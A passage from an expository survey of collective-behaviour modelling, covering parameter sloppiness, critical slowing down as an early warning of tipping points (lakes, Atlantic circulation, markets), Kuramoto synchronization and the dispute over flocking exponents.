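The eigenvalues depend on how the parameters are defined. In the decay example, dividing the sloppy combination by 19 and using the result as a new parameter makes the two eigenvalues equal without changing the model. Transtrum and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable change of parameters can turn the Fisher matrix into any other positive definite matrix. In *Beyond RG*, Strandkvist, Chvykov and Tikhonov (2020) go further and call the eigenvalues of such a matrix mathematically ill-defined.

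The geometric reply is to measure the widths of the manifold itself, which depend only on the predictions. Transtrum and colleagues report that these widths also fall roughly exponentially in sloppy models, and that the square roots of the eigenvalues approximate them well when the parameters are expressed as logarithms. The approximation can fail locally. In the decay example, the surface is about 3.5 units long, and with the first output held at 1.155, the other two can still move by about 0.86. The ratio is therefore about 4 to 1, whereas the eigenvalues imply 19 to 1. They overstate it because u and v are nearly equal, which puts the point near the fold, where the smaller eigenvalue is zero.

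Measuring widths solves the problem of units, but the widths still depend on which outputs one observes and how accurately. Strandkvist and colleagues describe this as a "choice of question", since one has to decide what to predict before asking which parameters matter. In the decay example, moving the rates apart hardly affects the three measurements but doubles the amount left at t = 10, from about 0.00005 to 0.0001. Someone who needs to know when a hazardous substance will fall below a very low limit therefore needs to know the parameter combination that the early data left undetermined.

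The same can happen in a population that follows the mean-field equation m = tanh(bm + h), where b is the majority force and h the shared bias. A steady majority of m = 0.10 could come from a majority force of 0.5 with a bias of 0.050, or from a majority force of 0.75 with a bias of 0.025. If the majority force then rises by 0.3, the majority grows to 0.23 in the first case and to 0.50 in the second. If the bias then disappears, the first population returns to an even split, while the second is above the threshold and keeps a majority of 0.37. Whether the majority lasts therefore depends on a difference in parameters that had no effect on the observed output.

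Transtrum and colleagues state that avoiding this requires the predictions to depend on the same stiff combinations as the data. For a forecast about new conditions, one can check this, to the extent that the model is accurate, by using it to calculate how the new outputs respond to the parameter directions that the old data left undetermined.

### How sloppiness differs from renormalization

Stiff and sloppy directions resemble the relevant and irrelevant parameters of the renormalization group, and in the coarsened Ising model they coincide with them. But the Fisher matrix measures only the effect of changing parameters within one family of models. It doesn't measure the effect of a rule change that no parameter represents. Two models can both be sloppy and still make different predictions. Renormalization can compare different micro-rules because it represents them as points in one space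 and can show that they flow to the same fixed point.

Strandkvist and colleagues trace this advantage to the fact that the systems physicists renormalize keep the same form when coarse-grained, with only their parameters changing. Most biological and social systems lack this property. In *Bayesian Renormalization*, Berman, Klinger and Stapleton (2023) try to do without physical scale by discarding the least distinguishable parameters first. They suggest defining a universality class as all models whose predictions are indistinguishable given the available data. One still has to compare the models' predictions to find out which belong to the same class, whereas an ordinary universality class lets one use the answer from a simpler system.

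Adding a parameter that gradually turns one rule into another extends the Fisher matrix to the second rule. The 13-parameter Ising model does this for links to more distant neighbours. But the modeller has to think of the alternative rule, and the matrix covers only small changes. For larger changes, Bouchaud recommends changing the rules of an agent-based model and checking whether its regimes survive. In Mark-0, the regimes were very robust to changes in the specification, although the boundaries between them moved. A small surrogate model fitted to language-model agents needs a similar check, because its stiff parameters may change when the agents or their instructions change.

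## Critical slowing down as a warning of tipping points

Forecasts can easily fail near a boundary between two regimes, so it would help to detect a nearby boundary from observations alone, without fitting a model. One possible sign is *critical slowing down*, in which a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as its stable state approaches the point where that state disappears. Ecologists and climate scientists, who have done most of the testing of this sign, call that point a *tipping point*.

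The mean-field population from earlier sections shows the effect. If each agent updates once per unit of time on average, the majority m follows

dm/dt = tanh(bm + h) − m,

where b is the majority force and h the shared bias. A small disturbance to a steady state then shrinks as e^(−λt), where λ = 1 − b(1 − m²) is the *recovery rate*. Suppose that b is 1.5 and that a population with a majority of 0.86 for one option slowly acquires a bias against it.

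| Bias h | Majority m | Recovery rate λ | Time for a disturbance to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 1.1 |
| −0.10 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 1.5 |
| −0.20 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 5.3 |
| −0.2075 | 0.58 | 0 | Never |

If the bias goes any further, this steady state no longer exists and the majority swings to −0.92, with support for the option falling from 79 per cent to 4 per cent. About halfway to the tipping point, the recovery rate has fallen by only a quarter, so most of the slowing comes late.

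### Why so many systems slow down

In this example the stable state merges with an unstable one and both vanish, which mathematicians call a *fold* or *saddle-node bifurcation*. Suppose that a variable x changes at a rate f(x), and that f also depends on some slowly changing condition. At the fold, f and its slope are both zero. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, expand f around that point and keep the lowest-order terms, which gives

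dx/dt = r − A(x − x_c)².

Here r is the remaining distance to the fold, x_c is the value of x at the fold, and A is a constant. The stable state lies at x_c + √(r/A), and its recovery rate is 2√(Ar). The recovery rate therefore halves each time r falls to a quarter of its value, whether x is plant density or the strength of an ocean current.

This generality has a different source from that of a renormalization fixed point. Renormalization removes differences between systems of many interacting units, and the resulting exponents depend on dimension and symmetry. The fold equation has only one variable, and the differences disappear because almost any smooth curve looks like a parabola close to its peak. This argument doesn't show that a large system reduces to one variable, or that an observer has chosen the right variable. The 2026 review *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* notes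 that a measured variable gives warning only if it strongly reflects the combination of variables that is losing stability.

### Estimating the recovery rate from fluctuations

The direct way to measure λ is to disturb the system and time its return. Nobody can do this to an ocean current, so researchers usually infer λ from natural fluctuations. Suppose that one takes a reading every Δt and that a random shock of fixed average size arrives between readings. Each deviation from the steady state is then φ times the previous one plus the new shock, where

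φ = exp(−λΔt).

φ is the *lag-one autocorrelation*, the correlation between successive readings. The variance of the readings is the variance of the shocks times 1/(1 − φ²). If Δt is 1 and λ falls from 1 to 0.1, φ rises from 0.37 to 0.90 and the variance factor rises from 1.16 to 5.5. If shocks arrive continuously instead, the variance is σ²/(2λ), where σ measures their strength, and the same fall in λ raises it tenfold.

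Both indicators need long records. According to Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, an estimate of the variance from a window of length T has a relative error of about √(2/(λT)). With T = 100, the error rises from 14 to 45 per cent as λ falls from 1 to 0.1, because slower fluctuations give fewer independent readings. Their formula for detecting a change implies that a window must cover roughly 80 of the original recovery times (1/λ) to detect a halving of the recovery rate reliably from the variance.

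### Controlled experiments

Laboratory populations slow down as the theory predicts. *Measuring complexity* (2019) describes an experiment in which Veraart and colleagues exposed cyanobacteria to increasing light and found that recovery slowed roughly as a power law.

Dai and colleagues used budding yeast, whose cells cooperate to break down the sucrose they need, so a sparse population dies out where a dense one survives. They raised the dilution factor, which acts as a death rate, until the population collapsed at about 1,600. *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions* reanalysed their data and reproduced the trends in their indicators. *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* describes a separate yeast experiment, in which the population was stable at a dilution factor of 1,400 and extinct at 1,600. In a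 fitted model, the tipping point was near 1,505, but the experimenters warn that measurements become noisier and take longer close to that point.

The best-known field experiment, reported in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011), changed the food web of a whole lake. At the start, small plankton-eating fish dominated the lake, and it had only 39 adult largemouth bass. The researchers added 42 more bass over two summers, which led to about 1,300 young bass in 2009. The predators gradually reduced the number of small fish, and by August 2010 the food web resembled that of a nearby control lake already dominated by bass.

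Carpenter and colleagues tracked chlorophyll, a measure of algae, in both lakes. In the altered lake its variance rose, its autocorrelation came close to 1, and its estimated recovery rate fell close to zero for part of 2009 and again until late July 2010. The control lake showed no such pattern. These signals came more than a year before the transition was complete, but after it had begun. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions were unusually favourable, with slow forcing, frequent measurements and a control. They did not test whether anyone could have reversed the change after the warning.

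### Forecasting a date for the Atlantic

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. Instruments have monitored it continuously only since 2004, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used the sea surface temperature south of Greenland minus twice the global average as a proxy going back to 1870. They found that the proxy's variance and autocorrelation had both risen above their earlier range by about 1970.

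To estimate when the circulation would collapse, they assumed that it is approaching a fold and that r has fallen steadily since 1924, in which case the square of the recovery rate falls linearly. On their fitted line, the recovery time lengthens from about four months in 1924 to nearly six in 1995, and the recovery rate reaches zero in 2057. A statistically more efficient fit of the whole equation gave 2065, with a 95 per cent interval from 2037 to 2109. The estimate depends on the proxy. Subtracting the global average once instead of twice moved it to 2123, with an interval from 2075 to 2288.

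Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested this method on 10,000 simulated records from a linear system that cannot tip, with a declining average and shocks that became more correlated over time. The method predicted a tipping date for every record. The significance test that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen applied to the historical record does not prevent these false predictions, because increasingly correlated shocks cause a real rise in both indicators.

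Ben-Yami and colleagues also simulated systems that do have a fold. The predicted dates were too early when shocks became more correlated over time, and too late when measurement errors shrank, as they have in real temperature records. The assumption of steady forcing is also doubtful, because the logarithm of carbon dioxide concentration has risen roughly linearly since 1850 but would continue to do so only in an extreme emissions scenario.

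This criticism applies mainly to the date. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2025), which Ben-Yami co-wrote, still argues that the circulation is approaching a tipping point. The evidence from climate models is mixed. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility of future Atlantic* notes that models of every level of complexity can produce an abrupt weakening given enough fresh water, but that none of the latest generation assessed by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change showed a collapse this century.

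### Tipping without slowing

A random shock can push a system out of a stable state before that state disappears. In the simulations that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen fitted to the Atlantic, variance measured over a 50-year window shows a reliable rise only from about 59 to 20 years before the fold. Earlier, the rise is too small to detect, and later, a random shock will probably tip the system before it reaches the fold.

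Financial crashes may be of this kind. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* (Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2016) found no consistent rise in autocorrelation before major crashes in three American and two European stock indices, although variance did rise. In the formulas above, stronger shocks raise σ²/2λ but leave φ unchanged, so the markets may have faced growing disturbances without becoming slower to recover. However, the test is weakened by the fact that prices behave much like a random walk, so their autocorrelation may already have been too high to rise much.

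Rising variance was an imprecise warning of financial crashes. Guttal and colleagues counted 16 episodes of strongly rising variance in 115 years of the Dow Jones index. Five preceded the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, four accompanied smaller crises, and seven were false alarms. The lead time ranged from three months to about five years.

Fast forcing is another way to tip without a bifurcation. If conditions change faster than a system can adjust, it may fall behind its moving stable state and enter the range of states that lead to a different one. The system would have stayed near its original stable state if the same change had been slow, so its recovery rate need not approach zero. Some systems even recover faster before they tip. Titus and Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, show that variance and autocorrelation fall if the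 range of states from which a system returns becomes narrower and steeper. In a model of cloud cover, *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* (2023) found no upward trend in autocorrelation before tipping in any of five variables.

### How often a warning is right

Many early successes came from records that researchers chose because the system had tipped. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares this to a prosecutor treating the small chance that an innocent person would match the evidence as the chance that the defendant is innocent. Similarly, the chance of seeing a warning before a known transition differs from the chance of a transition after a warning.

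Selecting records because they end in tipping can even create the warning signal. A system under constant conditions may occasionally tip by chance. A record that ends this way must contain an unusually large excursion, which raises the variance, so a collection of such records seems to show that the warning works. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) adds that any large excursion raises the variance, whether or not the system tips.

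O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, avoided this bias by including lakes that had not tipped. They analysed 44 plankton series that led up to a critical transition and 242 that did not, from nine lakes. Many lakes had changed abruptly, but only four of the 18 plankton groups met their criteria for a critical transition, which included signs of two alternative stable states.

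The best method combined several series and classified 59 per cent of cases correctly with monthly data and 71 per cent with yearly data. Both uncertainty ranges included 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. One common single-series method classified only 29 per cent correctly with yearly data. O'Brien and colleagues had chosen the data processing that gave each method its best results on the lakes that tipped, so a manager without that knowledge would probably do worse.

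They also tested EWSNet, a neural network trained to recognise approaching transitions. One version detected 92 per cent of the transitions in monthly data but also raised false alarms for 80 per cent of the series without one. At those rates, it would raise about 40 correct alarms and 194 false ones across the full set of 286 series. Only 17 per cent of its alarms would be correct, and 15 per cent of all series led to a transition anyway, so an alarm from this version provides almost no information. Another version, which used rescaled data, missed 88 per cent of transitions.

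*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026), a more recent field study, tested whether the hive temperature signal separates honey bee colonies that collapse from those that survive, and concluded that beekeepers could not act on the signal.

### Classifiers trained on simulated transitions

In 2021 Thomas Bury and colleagues trained a neural network on time series simulated from simple equations with known bifurcations. If real systems reduce to the same few equations near a tipping point, the network should be able to detect an approaching tipping point in systems it was not trained on. It can also use features of a series other than variance and autocorrelation.

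Later evaluations have been mixed. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) reports that such classifiers can give longer warning than slowing down, but are prone to false positives, especially on cases unlike their training data. Researchers have also tried to predict more than whether a transition is coming. *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* (Zhuge, Li and Chen, 2025) aims to predict where the tipping point lies, including from readings taken at irregular intervals. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) instead trains a network on many simulated runs of the Atlantic circulation, so that it can handle random shocks and fast forcing as well as a bifurcation.

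Training a classifier on a specific system should reduce false alarms, but it requires a good model of that system, and early warnings originally appealed to researchers because they were expected to work without one. O'Brien and colleagues ask whether the classifier adds anything, given such a model.

Evidence on human behaviour comes partly from individual patients. *Anticipating the direction of symptom progression using critical slowing down* studied symptom records, including data on a relapse into depression, and checked its results by shuffling the order of the readings. For one of its two data sets, it could not establish that symptoms shifted through the kind of bifurcation that causes slowing, and it notes that most applied studies have the same problem. *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks* applies the idea to simulated networks of interacting individuals.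 These networks are closer to a population of artificial agents, but the study did not test a real group.

### Inferring what comes next

A well-measured fall in the recovery rate is good evidence that a system is losing resilience, its ability to recover from a disturbance. Whether to act on it depends on how much harm a missed transition would do compared with a false alarm. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, recommend calculating the trade-off between these two errors for the available data before relying on any indicator.

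The fall in λ reveals little about what kind of transition will follow. *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions* points out that slowing also precedes smooth, reversible transitions. In *Detecting and distinguishing tipping points using spectral early warning signals*, Bury, Bauch and Anand (2020) add that the usual indicators may not distinguish a jump to a distant state from the start of regular oscillations. They look for the difference in the *power spectrum*, which measures how much of the variation occurs at each frequency.

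Two mean-field populations can have the same recovery rate and autocorrelation but change in very different ways. One has no bias, a majority force of 0.90 and an even split. The other has a bias of −0.203, a majority force of 1.5 and 82 per cent support for one option. Both have a recovery rate of 0.1 and, with one reading per unit of time, an autocorrelation of 0.90. If the majority force in the first population slowly rises to 1.05, a majority of 0.37 develops gradually, and it fades again if the force falls back. If the bias in the second falls by another 0.005, support drops to 4 per cent, and the old majority does not return until the bias rises to about +0.21.

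## Synchronization and flocking

Units in most of the earlier examples choose between two states, but in many populations each unit has an angle, which it adjusts towards the angles of others. Fireflies that flash together adjust their timing within a cycle, and birds in a flock adjust their direction of travel. Physicists have a standard simple model for each kind of alignment, and many variants of both. If universality holds outside equilibrium, changing the units' frequencies, noise or neighbours should often leave the transition to order unchanged.

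### The Kuramoto model

In 1975 Yoshiki Kuramoto proposed a model of N oscillators, each described only by its phase θ, its position in the cycle. Left alone, oscillator k advances at its own natural frequency ω_k. The other oscillators pull it towards their phases:

dθ_k/dt = ω_k + (K/N) Σ sin(θ_j − θ_k),

where the sum runs over all oscillators j and K is the strength of the coupling. The natural frequencies never change, so they are a form of quenched disorder.

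To define an order parameter, draw each phase as an arrow of length 1. The order parameter r is the length of the average arrow, and ψ is its direction. If the phases spread evenly round the cycle, r is 0, and if they all coincide, r is 1. The equation then becomes

dθ_k/dt = ω_k − Kr sin(θ_k − ψ),

so each oscillator responds only to the population average, as in the mean-field description.

Now measure all frequencies relative to their mean. If ω_k is smaller in size than Kr, the oscillator settles at the angle where the pull cancels its own frequency, and it is *locked*. Faster oscillators keep drifting and, for a symmetric spread of frequencies, contribute nothing on average. The locked oscillators must therefore produce the whole of r:

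r = ∫ g(ω) √(1 − ω²/(Kr)²) dω, taken from −Kr to Kr,

where g(ω) is the density of natural frequencies. When r is small, the locked band is narrow and g is close to g(0) throughout it, so the integral is about (π/2)g(0)Kr. Setting this equal to r gives the threshold

K_c = 2/(π g(0)).

One can solve the equation fully for a Lorentzian distribution, a peak with long tails that falls to half its height at a distance Δ from the centre. The solution gives K_c = 2Δ and r = √(1 − K_c/K). With Δ = 0.5, the threshold K_c is 1. At K = 1.25, r is √0.2, or about 0.45, and 54 per cent of the oscillators are locked.

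Just above the threshold, r grows as the square root of K − K_c, the same square-root law that the majority m follows in a mean-field population. *Kuramoto model with uniformly spaced frequencies* (2015) calls this similarity to a continuous phase transition Kuramoto's most striking result.

### How the spread of frequencies matters

The square-root law holds for any symmetric distribution with a single rounded peak, but fails if the peak is flat. If the frequencies are spread evenly between −γ and γ, the integral equals (π/2)g(0)Kr exactly as long as the locked band lies within this range, so at K = K_c every small r solves the equation. r can therefore grow until the band reaches the edge of the distribution. Pazó (2005) explains in *Thermodynamic limit of the first-order phase transition in the Kuramoto model* that, in an infinite population, r jumps from 0 to π/4 at K_c = 4γ/π and all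 the oscillators lock at once. Pazó also derived that the further increase in r above the jump scales as (K − K_c)^(2/3).

If γ is 0.785, the uniform distribution has the same g(0) as the Lorentzian above, so both populations have a threshold of 1. But at K = 1.01, r is 0.10 for the Lorentzian and 0.81 for the uniform distribution. The threshold therefore depends only on g(0), but predicting r just above it also requires the shape of the peak.

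*Transition to Collective Oscillations in Finite Kuramoto Ensembles* (2017) states that, among distributions with a single symmetric peak, only those with a flat top produce a jump. *Discontinuous transition to synchrony in the Kuramoto-Sakaguchi model with a uniform distribution* (2026) extends the result for uniform frequencies to a variant with a fixed lag in the coupling. Pazó acknowledges that small changes to a flat-topped distribution remove the jump. But r still rises very steeply when the top is nearly flat, and in practice an observer might not be able to tell this from a jump.

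The effect of population size also depends on the frequencies. At the threshold, r is zero in an infinite population and shrinks as a power of N in a finite one. That power was −1/4 for the mean-field population in earlier sections. In the Kuramoto model, the equation for r reduces at K_c to a balance between r³ and the error from having finitely many frequencies. If the frequencies are drawn at random, the number in the locked band is about Nr and fluctuates by about √(Nr). This changes the average by about √(Nr)/N, or √(r/N). Setting r³ equal to √(r/N) gives r ∝ N^(−1/5).

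In *Finite-size scaling, dynamic fluctuations, and hyperscaling relation in the Kuramoto model*, Hong, Chaté and colleagues (2015) confirmed this value in simulations. They also tried regular frequencies, each representing an equal share of the distribution, and found a power close to −2/5. In *Finite-size scaling of the Kuramoto model at criticality*, Park and Park (2024) repeated the regular case with ten times as many oscillators and runs about ten thousand times as long. Their estimate was near −0.37 for small populations but about −0.33 for large ones.

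| How one chooses the frequencies | Size of r at the threshold | Factor by which r falls when N rises 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| At random | N^(−0.20) | 4 |
| At regular intervals (Hong and colleagues) | N^(−0.40) | 16 |
| At regular intervals (Park and Park) | N^(−0.33) | 9 |
| At regular intervals, with a wider gap at the centre | N^(−0.49) | 30 |

The last row differs from the one above it by a tiny shift in the frequencies. Moving two oscillators from the edges of that distribution to its centre changes the power from −0.49 to −1/3, even in a population of 262,144. Park and Park attribute this sensitivity to the absence of noise and to every oscillator interacting with every other, and they do not expect it on a lattice or with random disturbances. It is therefore probably more a weakness of the idealized model than a problem for real populations. The difference between random and regular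 frequencies matters more in practice, because the frequencies of real oscillators such as fireflies are not regularly spaced.

István Kiss, Yumei Zhai and John Hudson tested the model with real oscillators in *Emerging Coherence in a Population of Chemical Oscillators* (2002). They placed 64 nickel electrodes in sulphuric acid, where the current through each electrode oscillates as the metal dissolves, and coupled them through resistors. The oscillations became coherent once the coupling passed a threshold, as Kuramoto's theory predicts. This supports the theory for oscillators with complicated chemistry, but 64 units are too few for a precise test of the exponent. According to the fit by Hong and colleagues, 64 oscillators with frequencies drawn at random from a bell curve would have an r of about 0.46 at the threshold, while r would be zero in an infinite population.

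### Coupling or a common signal

Synchrony alone does not show that units influence one another. Suppose that the oscillators ignore each other but all respond to an outside rhythm of strength F, as animals respond to daylight. If ψ is the phase of this signal, each oscillator follows

dθ_k/dt = ω_k − F sin(θ_k − ψ).

This is the equation for a coupled oscillator with F in place of Kr. In the Lorentzian example, a signal of strength 0.56 at the mean frequency locks the same 54 per cent of oscillators as a coupling of 1.25, and gives the same r of 0.45. In a very large population, an observer cannot distinguish signal from coupling using recordings of the steady state, however long they run. A shared bias creates the same problem in studies of agreement among voters or software agents.

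An experimenter can distinguish the coupled population from the driven one by intervening. Stopping half of the coupled oscillators, chosen at random, reduces the effective coupling from 1.25 to 0.625, which is below the threshold, and the rest lose synchrony. Stopping half of the driven oscillators leaves the rest as synchronized as before. If the experimenter instead blocks the driving signal, the driven oscillators return to their own frequencies and their r halves about every 1.4 units of time, while the coupled population stays synchronized.

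Both causes may act together, since coupling below the threshold amplifies a weak signal. In the Lorentzian example, r is about F/(K_c − K), so a population with K = 0.8 responds five times as strongly as one with no coupling. Blocking the signal would end this synchrony, which might wrongly suggest that coupling played no part. Stopping half of the oscillators would reveal the coupling, because r among the rest would fall to a third of its value. Kiss and colleagues could rule out a common signal as the main cause because they varied the coupling itself.

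### Alignment among moving units

The usual starting point for flocking is a model that Tamás Vicsek and colleagues published in 1995. At each step, every unit does the following, in the version that Mahault, Ginelli and Chaté (2019) simulated in *Quantitative Assessment of the Toner and Tu Theory of Polar Flocks*:

1. It averages the directions of all units within a distance of 1, including its own.
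2. It adds a random arrow, whose length η sets the noise.
3. It turns to the resulting direction and moves a fixed distance.

The order parameter is the length of the average direction arrow, like r for oscillators. Lowering the noise or raising the density takes the population from disorder to collective motion.

Also in 1995, John Toner and Yuhai Tu described a flock as a fluid with density ρ and velocity v. Their equations are

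∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρv) = 0,

∂v/∂t + λ₁(v·∇)v + λ₂(∇·v)v + λ₃∇|v|² = (a − c|v|²)v − ∇P + D₀∇²v + D₁∇(∇·v) + D₂(v·∇)²v + f.

The first equation means that units neither appear nor vanish. In the second, the term with a and c drives the flock towards a preferred speed of √(a/c). The D terms make neighbouring regions align, the pressure P evens out the density, and f is random noise. The λ terms describe how the flock's motion carries its pattern of velocities along.

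*Soft Active Matter* (2012) explains that Toner and Tu wrote these equations from symmetry alone, and that others later derived them by coarse-graining Vicsek's rule. A different rule that has the same symmetry and also conserves the number of particles should therefore change only the coefficients.

Moving units can keep a common direction in two dimensions. The *Mermin–Wagner theorem* forbids such order for arrows fixed in place with the same symmetry, if they are in equilibrium and have short-range interactions, but flocks are not in equilibrium. *Boundary and bulk perturbations in vectorial active matter* (2026) credits Toner with a simplified argument for why motion helps maintain this order.

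Suppose that each unit makes a small random error in direction at every step and passes it on to its neighbours. After a time t, errors have spread over some area A. The units in that area have made about At errors between them. Random errors add up as the square root of their number, so the average direction in the area is off by about

δ = √(At)/A = √(t/A).

When the arrows are fixed in place, errors in their directions spread by diffusion, covering a distance of about √t in each direction after time t. The area A over which an error spreads therefore grows in proportion to t, and the typical error δ in an arrow's direction does not shrink. An exact calculation shows that δ slowly grows, which eventually destroys the order.

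A moving unit whose direction is off by δ drifts sideways by about δt. This is much farther than √t, so the unit shares its error with many more units. If errors still spread by only √t along the direction of travel, the area A is about δt × √t, and the formula for δ gives δ ∝ t^(−1/6), so the errors now average out and the order survives.

### How collective motion begins

Vicsek and colleagues reported in 1995 that the order parameter grows continuously as the noise falls, as in the Ising model. In *Onset of collective and cohesive motion* (2004), Grégoire and Chaté simulated larger systems and concluded that the transition in two dimensions is always discontinuous, and that it had appeared continuous because the systems simulated earlier were small. Vicsek's group and a team led by Aldana challenged this conclusion. *Collective motion of self-propelled particles interacting without cohesion*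 (2007) presented a more extensive study in response, and the transition was again discontinuous.

The jump comes from a feedback between density and order. Where units are crowded, each has more neighbours and averages out more noise, so crowded regions align first. According to *The Physics of the Vicsek Model* (2015), dense, ordered bands then form and travel through a sparse, disordered background. The bands lie across the direction of motion and have a definite width, so a system too small to hold one cannot separate in this way, and its transition looks smooth. Small simulations of the five-state Potts model described earlier are misleading in a similar way.

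Later work supports Grégoire and Chaté. *Phase Diagram of the Two-Dimensional Vicsek Model* (2026) places a region of coexistence between the disordered "gas" and the uniformly ordered "liquid", much as drops and vapour coexist in a fluid. It divides this region into two parts, one of which has large areas of ordered liquid alongside areas of bands.

At high enough densities, part of the ordered liquid is only *metastable*, so a rare fluctuation can destroy it. *Coexistence phase of the two-dimensional Vicsek model* (2026) describes how such a fluctuation can start a front that moves against the flock, grows, and often reverses its direction. In two simpler models, the active Ising model and a flock of constant density, the ordered state is always metastable. Predicting that order will last in a very large flock therefore requires an estimate of how often these fronts appear, which critical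 exponents do not provide.

### The dispute over flocking exponents

Toner and Tu also predicted how fluctuations change with scale inside an ordered flock. In a region of width w across the direction of motion, the typical error in direction varies as w^χ. The corresponding length along the direction of motion grows as w^ζ, and the lifetime of a fluctuation grows as w^z. In the rough argument above, w is δt, so w grows as t^(5/6). This gives χ = −1/5, ζ = 3/5 and z = 6/5, the values Toner and Tu obtained by renormalization and believed to be exact.

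In 2012 Toner found that the original calculation had left out several terms that might matter. Mahault and colleagues later tested the calculated exponents in simulations of up to a few billion units. They confirmed that order survives in two dimensions, but found different exponents. Along the direction of motion, the data followed one power law below about 100 interaction ranges and another at larger scales. Earlier simulations had been about that size, which may explain why nobody had reported the change.

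| Flocks in two dimensions | χ | ζ | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Tu (1995) | −0.20 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Simulation (Mahault and colleagues) | −0.31 ± 0.02 | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 1.33 ± 0.02 |
| Theory (Chaté and Solon) | −0.333 | 1 | 1.333 |
| Theory (Jentsch and Lee) | −0.325 | 0.975 | 1.325 |

With the new values, a large flock holds its direction more steadily than Toner and Tu predicted. When a region becomes 100 times wider, the error in its average direction falls by a factor of 4.2 instead of 2.5. The number of units in a region still varies far more than it would if units moved independently. When the average number rises 100-fold, the simulations imply that the standard deviation rises about 47-fold, compared with 10-fold for independent units.

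The last two rows come from competing theories. Chaté and Solon (2024), in *Dynamic Scaling of Two-Dimensional Polar Flocks*, used the symmetries of the ordered state to derive values they consider exact. The rough argument reproduces these values if errors spread by δt along the direction of motion as well as sideways. This is plausible because a disturbance's speed depends on the local density, which also fluctuates.

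Jentsch and Lee (2024), in *A new universality class describes Vicsek's flocking phase in physical dimensions*, simplified the Toner–Tu equations and applied a form of renormalization that does not assume weak interactions. In two dimensions, the exponents they predict are too close to those of Chaté and Solon to distinguish using existing simulations. In three dimensions, they predict z = 1.65, whereas Mahault and colleagues measured about 1.77. Jentsch and Lee regard this as good agreement, but the gap is about four times the 0.03 error that Mahault and colleagues give for a related exponent, which the theory also predicts to be 1.65.

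*The inconvenient truth about flocks* (2025), which Toner, Jentsch and Lee later wrote with others, argues that no exact relations between these exponents are available for two-dimensional flocks with a fixed number of units. If so, the match between theory and simulation is still useful, but the claim to exact values fails.

Flocks whose members quickly reproduce and die form a separate universality class, because births and deaths keep the density effectively constant. Chaté and Solon derive the exponents χ = −1/4, ζ = 3/4 and z = 5/4 for these flocks, and their simulations agree, but an earlier simulation of theirs was compatible with the values from 1995. They attribute the difference to slow changes in the flock's overall direction, which they suppressed in the later work. *Hydrodynamics, Renormalization Group, and Universality Classes Far from Equilibrium* (2026) describes the exact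 calculation of these exponents as still debated, and *Emergent Symmetry in Constant-Density Flocks* (2026) also reports no consensus on their values.

Flocking systems therefore do not all belong to one universality class. The exponents depend on whether the number of units is conserved and whether the density can change. *Diversity of critical phenomena in the ordered phase of polar active fluids* (2025) describes four previously unreported critical points in the Toner–Tu equations, two of which fall outside every known class.

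### Starlings and midges

In *Interaction ruling animal collective behavior depends on topological rather than metric distance* (2008), Michele Ballerini and colleagues concluded that each starling in a flock responds to a roughly fixed number of others, whereas a unit in the Vicsek model responds to all others within a fixed distance. They reconstructed the three-dimensional positions of starlings in flocks over Rome and found that a bird's nearest neighbours tend to lie to its side rather than directly ahead or behind. This pattern faded after about the sixth or seventh neighbour, whether the flock was dense or sparse.

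The evidence is indirect because it comes from where birds fly, not from watching one bird react to another. But the difference would matter for a forecast. If each bird responds to neighbours within a fixed distance, the flock loses links when it spreads out, for example under attack by a falcon. It keeps them if each bird responds to a fixed number of neighbours, which also removes the most direct reason for crowded regions to align first.

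Researchers have also found that the correlation length in some animal groups grows with group size. In a flock, this does not imply a nearby critical point, because when members align in a common direction that can take any value in a continuous range, their fluctuations are correlated over long distances throughout the ordered state.

Swarms of midges test universality more sharply. The midges hover in one place without a common direction, yet their velocities are strongly correlated. The relaxation time of these correlations grows as ξ^z, where ξ is the correlation length. *Dynamical renormalization group approach to the collective behaviour of swarms* (2019) cites a measured z of about 1, compared with about 2 for simulated Vicsek swarms, and suggests that self-propulsion may not be the main cause of the difference.

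The missing ingredient may be inertia in turning. In Vicsek's rule, neighbours change a unit's direction at once, whereas with inertia they change how fast it turns, and the turn then continues for a while. In *Natural Swarms in 3.99 Dimensions* (2021), Cavagna, Di Carlo and colleagues calculated z with and without each ingredient.

| Ingredients of the theory | z | Slowing when the correlation length doubles |
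|---|---|---|
| Neither self-propulsion nor inertia | 2 | 4.0 |
| Self-propulsion only | 1.73 | 3.3 |
| Inertia only | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Both | 1.35 | 2.5 |
| Measured in midges | 1.37 ± 0.11 | 2.6 |

Cavagna and colleagues also simulated swarms with both ingredients and found z = 1.35 ± 0.04. The calculation's only input from midge data was the evidence that both ingredients matter. They knew of no earlier renormalization prediction that had passed a test on living, self-propelled systems. The results of an experiment on swimming bacteria, for example, had not matched theory.

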